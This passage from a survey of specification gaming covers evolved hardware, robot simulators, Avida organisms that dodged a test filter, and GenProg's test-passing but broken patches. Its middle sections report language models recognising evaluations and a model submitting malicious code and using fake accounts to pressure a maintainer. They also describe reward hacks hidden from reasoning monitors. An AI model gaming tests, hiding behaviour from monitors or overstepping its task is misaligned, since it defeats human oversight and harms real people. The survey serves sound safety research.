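| That chip and another, averaged | 0.5 | 0.7 | Honest circuit |
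| Five chips, four of which share the quirk, averaged | 0.8 | 0.7 | Exploit |
| The same five chips, lowest score counts | 0 | 0.7 | Honest circuit |

Adding a second chip is enough to reverse the result if the quirk is rare, but if it is common, the exploit still has the higher average score. Using the lowest score instead fixes this as long as at least one chip lacks the quirk. However, it can make early search harder, because a circuit that works on only some chips gets no credit until it works on all of them.

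Gordon and Bentley describe in *On Evolvable Hardware* how Thompson tried to evolve a robust tone discriminator. He listed the conditions that affected the circuit, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing differences, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then evolved the final population from the first experiment further on five chips kept at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the circuits would behave under combinations of conditions that none of the five chips had experienced. Thompson returned to the problem with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

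Other researchers, at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved digital circuits in simulation and banned feedback loops so that no circuit could depend on the exact timing of its gates. The ban ensured that the circuits behaved the same way on the real chip as in simulation, but it also excluded designs like Thompson's, which was full of loops.

Adrian Stoica and colleagues found that circuits evolved on a chip did not always work in simulation, the opposite of the usual problem. They scored some members of each generation on hardware and others in a simulator, a method they called mixtrinsic evolution. A circuit's descendants would then have to do well in both, which made them less likely to depend on a quirk found in only one. Gordon and Bentley note that Stoica's group also suggested rewarding circuits that behaved differently on the chip and in the simulator, in order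 to find physical effects that the simulator left out.

Few people could follow up Thompson's experiments directly, because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series and later manufacturers didn't document the format of the bits that configure their chips. According to *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, researchers had largely abandoned this way of evolving circuits until open-source tools made it practical again. The paper presents a new evolved tone discriminator.

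### Too little noise and too much

Evolving robot controllers on real equipment was slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment with the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. It took 65 hours to evolve a controller that could drive the robot around without hitting anything. Simulation was much faster, but controllers often performed worse on the real robot than in simulation, a problem called the reality gap.

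One idea was to add random errors, or noise, to the simulation. In 1994 Craig Reynolds published experiments in which programs evolved to steer a simulated vehicle around obstacles. Those that evolved without noise were brittle. A program that faces the same few trials every time can fit their exact details, but if every sensor reading is slightly and unpredictably wrong, it can't depend on the exact values.

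Noise also makes the scores less reliable. Suppose two controllers have true scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and noise typically shifts each trial's result by 0.2 (one standard deviation). If the errors follow a bell curve, the worse controller will come out ahead about 36% of the time with one trial each. Averaging 16 trials each reduces this to about 8%, but takes 16 times as long. Reynolds found that evolution slowed markedly once noise caused about as much variation in the scores as real differences between the programs did. When he wrote the paper, his experiments had not yet produced a robust controller.

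In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey at Sussex tested how much noise a robot simulator should include. They built a simulator of the Khepera robot from measurements of a real one and evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and approaching a light. They compared simulations with no noise, with about as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and with twice that much. The robot's real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour best when the simulation had about the measured amount of noise.

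Noise was supposed to stop controllers from exploiting the simulator, but both too little and too much caused problems. When there was too little, a controller could rely on readings more exact than a real sensor provides. Jakobi later explained that too much noise also failed because the extra noise was present in every trial, and controllers evolved that made use of it. These controllers were reliably fit in the simulator and "failed miserably" on the robot. For example, a controller might count on random jitter to shake the robot out of corners, and then get stuck when the real motors ran more smoothly.

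### Minimal simulations

Most researchers at the time thought the answer was an accurate simulator with the right amount of noise. Critics replied that as robots and tasks grew more complicated, such simulators would become so slow and hard to build that they would save no time. Jakobi proposed to stop aiming for accuracy. A simulator only has to be right about the things a controller uses, so he tried to control which things those were.

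He first tested his three-step method on a task in which a Khepera robot drove up a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and then had to turn towards that side at a T-junction.

1. List the interactions between robot and world that are sufficient for the behaviour, and model those. Jakobi chose how the robot moves when its motors run, how its infrared sensors respond to the walls of a long straight corridor, and how its light sensors respond to a lamp. The infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so nearly everywhere in the maze the robot might as well be in an endless corridor.
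2. Everything else in the simulation is filler, such as the sensor readings at the junction itself, where the corridor model is wrong. Change the filler at random from one trial to the next, so much that a controller depending on it will do badly in some trials.
3. Change the modelled interactions a little from trial to trial as well, by about as much as the model might be wrong. A controller then has to cope with a range of slightly different robots, and the real one should fall within that range.

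The second step is hard because the program must return a particular number even if the designer knows only that a sensor returns something between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. If the program always returns 7, controllers may come to depend on the 7. If it always picks a number at random from the whole range, they may come to depend on the randomness, as in the 1995 experiment. Jakobi's solution was to change the rule for choosing the number between trials and keep only the range fixed. The sensor might return a constant 7 in one trial and fluctuate in the next.

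This made the simulator very small, with about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables containing 152 numbers in total. It didn't model a complete T-maze. According to Jakobi, controllers that did reliably well in the simulator were extremely robust on the real robot, as were controllers from a second experiment. In that experiment, a robot suspended from a gantry had to use a camera to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle.

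Jakobi hypothesised that a simulation's inaccuracy doesn't matter as long as its designer follows these steps. Two successes on tasks he chose himself are limited support for such a broad claim, and he described the method as preliminary. He also named several ways it can go wrong. The designer may not notice some of the filler, which often enters as a by-product of the programming. The designer may leave out so much of the world that the robot can't do the task with what remains. Or the simulation may vary so much that no controller evolves to cope with it. In the last two cases the search fails, which the designer can see before putting a controller on a robot. Overlooked filler is more dangerous because the controllers still score well in simulation.

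Thompson wanted evolution to discover uses for things a designer hadn't thought of. The method also prevents this, because a minimal simulation contains only what its designer thought of. Jakobi, who worked in the same department as Thompson, acknowledged this limitation and cited Thompson's circuit as a "beautiful example" of what Thompson's approach could produce.

Researchers also continued to use careful simulators. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson and Husbands, connected a physical chip of configurable transistors to a simulated robot and evolved circuits on the chip to control it. As in 1995, they set the noise in the simulated sensors and motors to the level measured on the real ones. The circuits then worked on the physical robot. In some experiments they also required each circuit to work in several areas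 of the chip, a version of Thompson's remedy.

### Letting the real robot vote

Jakobi's method uses the real robot only at the end. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux argued in *The Transferability Approach* (2013) that it should also be used during the search. They suspected that the controllers that score best in simulation often exploit something the simulator models badly. If so, scoring well in simulation partly conflicts with transferring to the robot, and a search that selects only for score will tend to pick controllers that don't transfer.

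They therefore gave each controller two scores, one for its performance in simulation and one for how closely the real robot was likely to match the simulated behaviour. Measuring the second on the robot for every controller would have been as slow as evolving on the robot, so they tested only a few and measured how far the real behaviour departed from the simulated one. They then used these measurements to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts this difference for all the other controllers. The search kept the controllers that offered the best compromises between the two scores.

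Koos and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate a maze and on a four-legged robot that had to walk. In both cases they found efficient controllers that transferred well after only about ten experiments on the real robot. They compared their method with others, including a noise-based approach inspired by Jakobi's.

Jakobi's approach requires the designer to know which parts of the simulator are unreliable. The transferability approach gets that information from tests on the robot, including information about faults that nobody suspected. But ten experiments cover few behaviours, and the surrogate must estimate the rest. A controller that exploits the simulator in a way unlike anything yet tested on the robot may wrongly receive a good predicted score.

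### Domain randomisation

Deep learning researchers who trained robots in simulation met the reality gap again. From 2017 many of them used domain randomisation, which changes the simulator at random during training so that the real world will look like one more variation. Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced the name that year. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a table using only labelled simulated images, in which they randomised features such as textures, lighting and camera position. The images were crude, but the network could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Later in 2017, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target while they randomised properties such as mass and friction.

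This is close to Jakobi's method. Randomising the textures corresponds to his second step, because the colour of a table is irrelevant to a program that has to find a box on it. Randomising mass and friction corresponds to his third. Peng's team also chose new random values for most of these physical properties at the start of each episode and kept them fixed until it ended, as Jakobi had recommended after controllers learned to exploit constant noise. In 1997 he wrote that he saw no reason why his techniques couldn't be adapted to other kinds of engineering. The resemblance doesn't by itself show whether the later researchers borrowed the idea or arrived at it independently, since anyone who trains in an inaccurate simulator has a reason to think of it.

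Deep learning added to Jakobi's method. Peng's policy had a memory, so it could work out from the puck's first movements how slippery the table was and adjust its pushes, instead of using one way of pushing for every table. Jakobi had left the designer to find an amount of variation that was sufficient but not overwhelming. OpenAI automated that choice in its 2019 work on a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. Training began in a single simulated environment, and the program widened the range of conditions only when the policy performed well enough in the existing ones.

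Varying the test conditions does not remove an exploit that works under every condition sampled. An exploit that works in 90% of possible conditions has about a 59% chance of working in all of five randomly chosen ones. Even unlimited samples won't help if they all share the fault. If mass and friction are randomised but the collision code is not, a bug in that code will be present in every simulated world. Jakobi's method requires that the different versions of the filler share nothing a controller could use, and he admitted that this might be very difficult to ensure. Varying the test is also less useful when candidates can detect that they are being tested, as some digital organisms could.

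A trial on the real robot will usually expose a collision bug, because the bug exists only in the simulator. It wouldn't expose the problem with Sims's tall creatures, because falling over would score just as well on a real floor.

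## Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, who studies digital evolution at Michigan State University, found digital organisms that stopped reproducing when he tested them but reproduced faster than their ancestors outside the tests. Adrian Thompson's circuits had no separate behaviour for tests, though they worked only in conditions like those they were tested in.

### Programs that compete for processor time

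Ofria's organisms ran in Avida, a software world for experiments on evolution. According to Discover (2005), the physicist Chris Adami, Ofria's former adviser, set out in the late 1990s to create conditions in which a computer program could evolve the ability to add. He wrote primitive self-copying programs and gave them numbers at regular intervals. At first they could do nothing with the numbers.

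An Avida organism is a loop of simple instructions that runs on its own virtual processor. It can read numbers from its surroundings, combine them and output the result. To reproduce, it copies its instructions one at a time into empty memory. *The effect of natural selection on the performance of maximum parsimony* explains that the copy command sometimes writes the wrong instruction, and that these errors are the mutations.

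Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The experimenter can also encourage particular tasks, such as a logical operation on two input numbers, by giving more processor time to organisms that perform them. The extra time lets these organisms run their code faster and reproduce sooner. Researchers have used Avida in hundreds of studies, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

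### A filter against faster replication

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates, where the fastest replicator doesn't always win. Suppose a fast type makes 10 offspring a day and any mutation kills the offspring that carries it, while a slow type makes 8 and only one mutation in four is fatal. If 10% of offspring mutate, the fast type leaves 9 survivors and the slow type 7.8. If 50% mutate, the fast type leaves 5 and the slow type 7.

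In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke and colleagues used Avida to evolve 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair adapting to a higher mutation rate. They then ran competitions within the pairs whose replication rates differed markedly. In each of these pairs, the slower replicator won once the mutation rate was high enough.

An organism can gain an advantage by copying itself faster or by tolerating mutations better, and Ofria wanted to study tolerance separately. According to Lehman and colleagues, he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

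Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test with a measured rate of zero because the filter deleted only mutants that replicated too fast.

This trick would have put an organism at very little disadvantage. The organism needed some instruction that made copying depend on the input, and if the test numbers rarely appeared in the main population, it would rarely stop copying there. It could then keep any mutation that made it copy faster.

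Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. Varying the test conditions had helped with Nick Jakobi's robot controllers, and it helped here too, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time might not perform it during its test, and could then benefit from it in the main population.

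Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms then gained no advantage by behaving differently in a separate test. Comparing each organism with its ancestors instead of only its parent would also catch gradual increases. If a parent-only filter missed increases of 1%, a lineage could double its replication rate in about 70 generations. Lehman and colleagues call the fix successful but give no measurements.

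Neither the abstract of the 2001 paper nor the outline of the experiment in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* mentions the filter or the organisms that evaded it. The episode may have come from a side experiment. Lehman and colleagues published the detailed account in 2018.

### Why chance behaviour paid

A simple calculation shows how a mutant can gain by performing a task at random. This is an illustration, not data from Ofria's experiment. Suppose that performing a task doubles an organism's speed and that a mutant performs it with probability $p$. The mutant passes its single test with probability $1-p$ and then grows on average $1+p$ times as fast as its rivals. After $n$ generations, its expected number of descendants relative to a rival's is

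$$A_n = (1-p)(1+p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5$, this is 0.75 after one generation, so the mutant is still worse off on average. After two generations it is 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125, so the mutant is now better off on average.

| Chance of performing the task | Chance of passing the test | Expected advantage after 2 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.09 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.13 | 29 |
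| 90% | 10% | 0.36 | 61 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A mutant that always performs the task never survives the test. One that performs it 90% of the time usually dies too, but the few that survive multiply so quickly that this type has the highest expected advantage in the table after ten generations.

The calculation assumes that nobody tests the mutant's descendants. In Ofria's setup, exact copies did escape testing, because only a new mutation triggered a test, but mutated descendants faced it again. Suppose instead that he had tested every organism in every generation against the original replication rate. Expected growth per generation would then have been

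$$(1-p)(1+p) = 1-p^2$$

This is below 1 for any positive $p$, so performing the task at random would never have paid.

### Selection for what a test misses

Ofria's filter deleted improvements that appeared in the test, but every improvement was still an advantage in the main population, so only those the test missed could spread. More generally, if a filter removes only the visible forms of an advantageous trait, selection favours the hidden forms.

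The Price equation, which George Price developed for evolutionary biology in 1970, describes this change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for language models trained by reinforcement learning:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

In a population of organisms, $s$ is how much of a trait one organism has, $T$ is the trait's average across the population, and $\omega$ is the factor by which selection changes that organism's share of the population. For a language model, the population is its possible answers. The second term covers changes in the trait itself and is zero if each organism or answer keeps the trait it had.

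Suppose 100 mutants have improved replication and 10 of them don't show it in the test. Let $s$ be 1 for those 10 and 0 for the others. If the filter deletes the other 90, each remaining mutant's share grows tenfold, so $\omega = 10$. The covariance is 0.1 × 10 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the share with $s = 1$ rises from 10% to 100%. No organism has changed its behaviour. If all 100 had shown the improvement in the test, the filter would have deleted them all, as intended.

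Soubki and colleagues focus mainly on traits that spread because they happen to accompany success. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers, but included someone's suggested answer in each prompt. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The equation closely tracked changes in how readily the model followed wrong suggestions, although the reward did not measure this. The equation also applies to hiding from Ofria's filter, even though hiding directly caused an organism's survival.

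Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These methods can only track traits that someone has thought to measure. Ofria noticed his problem because he was also recording replication rates in the main population.

### Language models that recognise evaluations

AI developers and government institutes test language models for dangerous behaviour, and a model that recognises these tests may behave better in them than in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025. Their paper, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), examines whether models can tell a test from real use and whether they tend to do so.

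The two measurements can give very different results, as AISI found with Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

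*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It also checked the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while working, for statements that the results of its commands were fabricated.

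| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often but suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI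 disagree about which explanation is right.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because a model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. If the model suspects an alignment test, it may hold back, so the test underestimates how often it would attack in real use. If it thinks the internet is simulated, it may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, and the test may then overestimate the danger.

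Equal scores can also have different causes. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. When Opus 5.5 stopped short, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore score worse if attacking were easier.

Direct questions would have been a poor test of Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it was left to continue the task without being asked, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

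Anthropic has also looked for test awareness in its models' internal activity instead of relying on what they write. An investigator examines this activity with interpretability tools, and a judge model scores how far awareness of a test shaped the model's behaviour. The forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the published results. Awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

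None of these measurements shows that training selected models for recognising tests, as Ofria's filter selected organisms for recognising them. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes could select for this ability. But a more capable model might also recognise tests without such selection, because it reasons better and has read more about how researchers test AI.

### A penalty on written reasoning

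*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a penalty can hide behaviour without reducing it. It describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's chain of thought, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning a shortcut, even if it still took it.

In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that open discussion of hacking, measured by related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. It also reports that the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

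If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This conversion is rough because features of a solution aren't a count of hacks. But it suggests that the 61% drop mostly reflects how the model wrote about its hacks, and that someone reading the reasoning would still have found most of them.

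Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The experiment was limited, since Google analysed one small existing run that wasn't part of any production model.

Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This keeps the reasoning more useful for detecting hacks, much as a held-out test is useful because nobody selects on it. It doesn't stop the hacking, which requires a better reward or a way to detect hacks in the solutions. Ofria's last fix worked on the equivalent of the solutions, since he stopped relying on a separate test and tracked the organisms' replication directly.

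### What the organisms did not know

Ofria's organisms appeared to play dead because mutation had produced programs that stopped copying themselves when they received certain numbers as input. The filter, which deleted faster mutants, left these programs in the population. They had no model of the experimenter, the test or the deletion rule. Their response depended on those particular numbers, so changing the inputs was enough to stop it.

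A language model can recognise a test it has never encountered from what it knows about computers and the people who test AI. In one AISI exercise, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of a simulated copy of GitHub, a code-sharing site, and concluded that the site was real. In another exercise, it decided the site was fake. A tester has to make the whole scenario plausible to fool such a model, whereas Ofria only had to vary some numbers to fool his digital organisms.

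A model can also mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5 did during the July incident when it treated a real maintainer as part of the exercise. Making tests more realistic may not be enough, because a model that can't tell a test from real use may treat real people as simulated. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same way in both cases. If training achieved this, the distinction would matter less.

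Developers can follow Ofria's final repair by monitoring models in real use, where there is no separate test to recognise. However, Ofria only had to track how fast each organism reproduced. A monitor for a language model has to judge whether each action is acceptable, and it may rely on the model's own account of what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in an earlier Anthropic incident, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

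## Evolved programs that passed their tests without working

Charles Ofria's digital organisms were of interest only for research. Researchers who want useful software usually score candidate programs on a set of tests, but a program can pass the tests without doing its job. A program with access to its own score may also change it, as Douglas Lenat discovered at Stanford in the early 1980s.

### A heuristic that took credit for other discoveries

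Lenat's program Eurisko looked for new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields ranging from number theory to chip design. It designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. Eurisko resembled an evolutionary algorithm in that it made variants of its own heuristics and gave each one a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 to record how useful it had been. But it wasn't a standard evolutionary algorithm, because heuristics guided most of its changes.

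H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, soon reached a worth of 999. The researchers were excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that they monitored it and found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code into a protected layer that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Even with such a layer, heuristics that can record real discoveries can also record false ones unless the protected code verifies each claim.

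In another experiment, which Lenat calls ill-advised, Eurisko created a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. That heuristic happened to be one of the first Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem.

### Programs that filled up with useless code

In the early 1990s, researchers in genetic programming noticed that their programs kept getting longer without getting better, which they called bloat. Much of the extra code never ran, or ran without affecting the result. The fitness function took no account of length, so nothing stopped programs from growing. Fitness exploitation also comes from what a fitness function leaves out, but bloat isn't exploitation in the strict sense, since a bloated program may do its task perfectly well.

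In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) evolved programs that steered a simulated ant along a trail, both with and without selection for fitness. The comparison showed that selection caused the programs to grow longer. They argue that a search with a fixed fitness function soon finds mostly new programs that score the same as existing ones. Usually, far more long programs than short ones produce a given behaviour, so the search tends to drift towards long programs.

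For example, suppose that three instructions in a fixed order do the job, and that the language also has an instruction that does nothing. There is one way to write the program with three instructions. With ten, the three working instructions can occupy any three of the ten positions:

$$\binom{10}{3} = 120$$

With twenty, there are 1,140 ways. Another theory is that useless code protects a program's offspring. If crossover replaces a piece of code that does nothing, the offspring works as well as its parent did.

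The best-known remedy is a length penalty, also called parsimony pressure. If $f(x)$ is the original fitness of program $x$ and $\ell(x)$ its length, the program is selected on

$$f(x) - c\,\ell(x)$$

Choosing $c$ is difficult. Suppose one program passes 8 of 10 tests with 40 instructions, and an empty program passes 3 because those tests expect no output. If $c$ is 0.01, the first program scores 7.6 and the empty program scores 3. If $c$ is 0.2, the first program scores 0 and the empty program wins. A later method recalculates $c$ in every generation as the covariance of length and fitness divided by the variance of length. This is the slope of the line that best predicts fitness from length, so subtracting the penalty removes the average advantage of longer programs.

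Many researchers instead set a maximum length and, when an offspring exceeded it, kept a copy of the parent. Programs just under the limit produced the most oversized offspring, so they were copied unchanged most often, and the population filled up with programs close to the limit. Giving oversized offspring a fitness of zero avoids this.

### How GenProg repaired a program

Most early genetic programming built small programs from scratch, whereas automated program repair tries to fix a bug in a large program that people already use. The review *Automated Program Repair* describes fixing a bug as arguably harder than detecting it. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced GenProg, the best-known evolutionary repair tool, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009).

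They explain it with a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. If the first number is zero, the program prints the right answer but then subtracts zero from the second number forever. GenProg repairs it as follows:

1. The user supplies tests. One test fails because of the bug (for 0 and 55, the program should print 55 and stop). The others already pass and show what the program must still do, such as printing 21 for 1071 and 1029.
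2. GenProg records which statements run during each test. This is fault localisation. Statements that run only in the failing test get a weight of 1, and those that also run in a passing test get 0.01 or 0. Mutations therefore concentrate on the lines that handle a first number of zero.
3. A mutation deletes a statement, swaps it with another, or inserts another after it, with equal probability. GenProg can't write new statements. It copies them from elsewhere in the program, on the assumption that a program that forgets a check in one place often performs it in another.
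4. GenProg compiles each variant and runs the tests. Its fitness is a weighted sum of the tests it passes.
5. Once a variant passes every test, GenProg removes whatever parts of the change it can without making a test fail.

In the example, GenProg copied the program's final "exit" statement to just after the line that prints the answer, which is the correct repair. It also inserted a useless subtraction, which the clean-up step at the end removed. Across ten test programs, this step reduced the average change from 54 lines to 4, so GenProg removed useless code without a length penalty.

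The fitness function gave 1 point for each originally passing test and 10 for the failing one:

$$\text{fitness}(P) = 1 \times (\text{old tests passed}) + 10 \times (\text{bug tests passed})$$

With five old tests and one bug test, the unrepaired program scores 5 and a full repair scores 15. A variant that passes the bug test but fails the other five scores 10, twice the original's score. For example, a program that prints the second number and exits gives the right answer for 0 and 55. Such a variant can spread during the search, but GenProg stops only when a variant passes every test. The total score also doesn't show which tests a variant passed, and some later methods consider each test separately when selecting variants.

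GenProg repaired all ten programs, which totaled 63,000 lines, and successful runs took about three minutes on average. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight programs totaling 5.1 million lines.

Weimer and colleagues had already reported in 2009 that their method, GenProg, "aggressively prunes functionality" unless a test protects it. GenProg stopped an infinite loop in one program by removing its handling of a common type of comment, and fixed a security hole in a game by no longer reading the player's preferences. When they left out the one test that sent data to a web server, GenProg fixed the server by disabling the feature that handled such data.

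### The empty list, the missing file and the sleeping program

According to the slides for Westley Weimer's 2013 conference keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was sorted. GenProg's repair made the program output nothing, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same items as the input.

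In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One variant deleted the file and produced no output. According to Lehman and colleagues, the other variants then received perfect scores too, so many programs suddenly appeared perfect although all of them were clearly broken. Deleting the file therefore gave that variant no advantage over its rivals. One unlucky mutation could corrupt the scores of the whole population without any gradual selection for tampering.

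The 2009 paper had warned that a program that removes a temporary file might evolve into one that deletes every file on the computer. It recommended running the variants in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but this protects the test answers only if they are stored outside the sandbox.

To stop infinite loops, GenProg also limited how much processor time a program could use, but some variants stayed under the limit by sleeping forever, which uses almost none. Other variants did damage without improving their scores. Some used up memory until the operating system began killing programs at random, sometimes including GenProg. Others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, which ran the computers, warned the developers that they looked like spammers.

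Weimer concluded that people who write tests for automatic repair should ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass them. An empty program passes any test that only checks that some bad text is absent from the output. Such a test may be good enough for human programmers, who wouldn't normally fix a sorting program by making it print nothing.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly improved programs in all these cases. This may be true of the individual stories, but it proved too optimistic about GenProg's published results.

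### Two correct repairs out of 105

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches from the 2012 experiment. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test used in the search, and correct if it fixed the defect. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct.

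They also checked two related tools. RSRepair makes similar edits but searches at random, and AE tries to avoid testing equivalent patches more than once. The table counts defects rather than patches, since a tool could produce several patches for the same defect.

| Tool | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
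| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg accepted 304 patches that failed the tests it was using, because the code running those tests often didn't check the output. Most of the tests for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, which let through 137 of the bad patches.

The other 167 were patches to PHP, a programming language whose test script was written in PHP. GenProg's testing code ran that script on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could break the script that was meant to detect it. Sometimes the script crashed. Unix stores crashes and a program's own error code in different parts of one number, and the testing code discarded the part that recorded the crash. The remaining part was zero, which the testing code treated as success.

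Weimer had described the crash problem in the 2013 keynote, where he gave GenProg's repair as "always segfault", meaning always crash. The developers had corrected that error in their benchmark by the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper. But the benchmark still ran PHP's tests on the patched version of PHP, and the libtiff tests still did not check the output.

Even the plausible patches were mostly wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or making a function or the program stop early. Typically, only the test that exposed the bug used the affected feature, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. One patch to libtiff removed a faulty check and reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files.

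To test how well deletion alone would perform, they built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. As the table shows, it did at least as well as the three more complicated tools. Its three correct patches fixed defects for which removing functionality was the right repair. Kali does on a large scale what Weimer had recommended for a single test. Its patches passed the tests for 27 of 105 defects even though it can only remove functionality, so passing those tests is weak evidence of a repair.

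Qi and colleagues worked in an MIT laboratory that was developing competing repair tools, and they judged for themselves which patches were correct. But for each incorrect GenProg patch, they supplied a test that it fails, so others can check that part of the result. They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in what the program did, so scoring GenProg at 2 out of 105 is somewhat harsh.

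### Whether better tests would have helped

Weimer's keynote described a repair as only as good as the weaker of the repair technique and the test suite. In the web server example, adding one test had been enough to get a good repair, so the obvious remedy for GenProg's failures was to write better tests.

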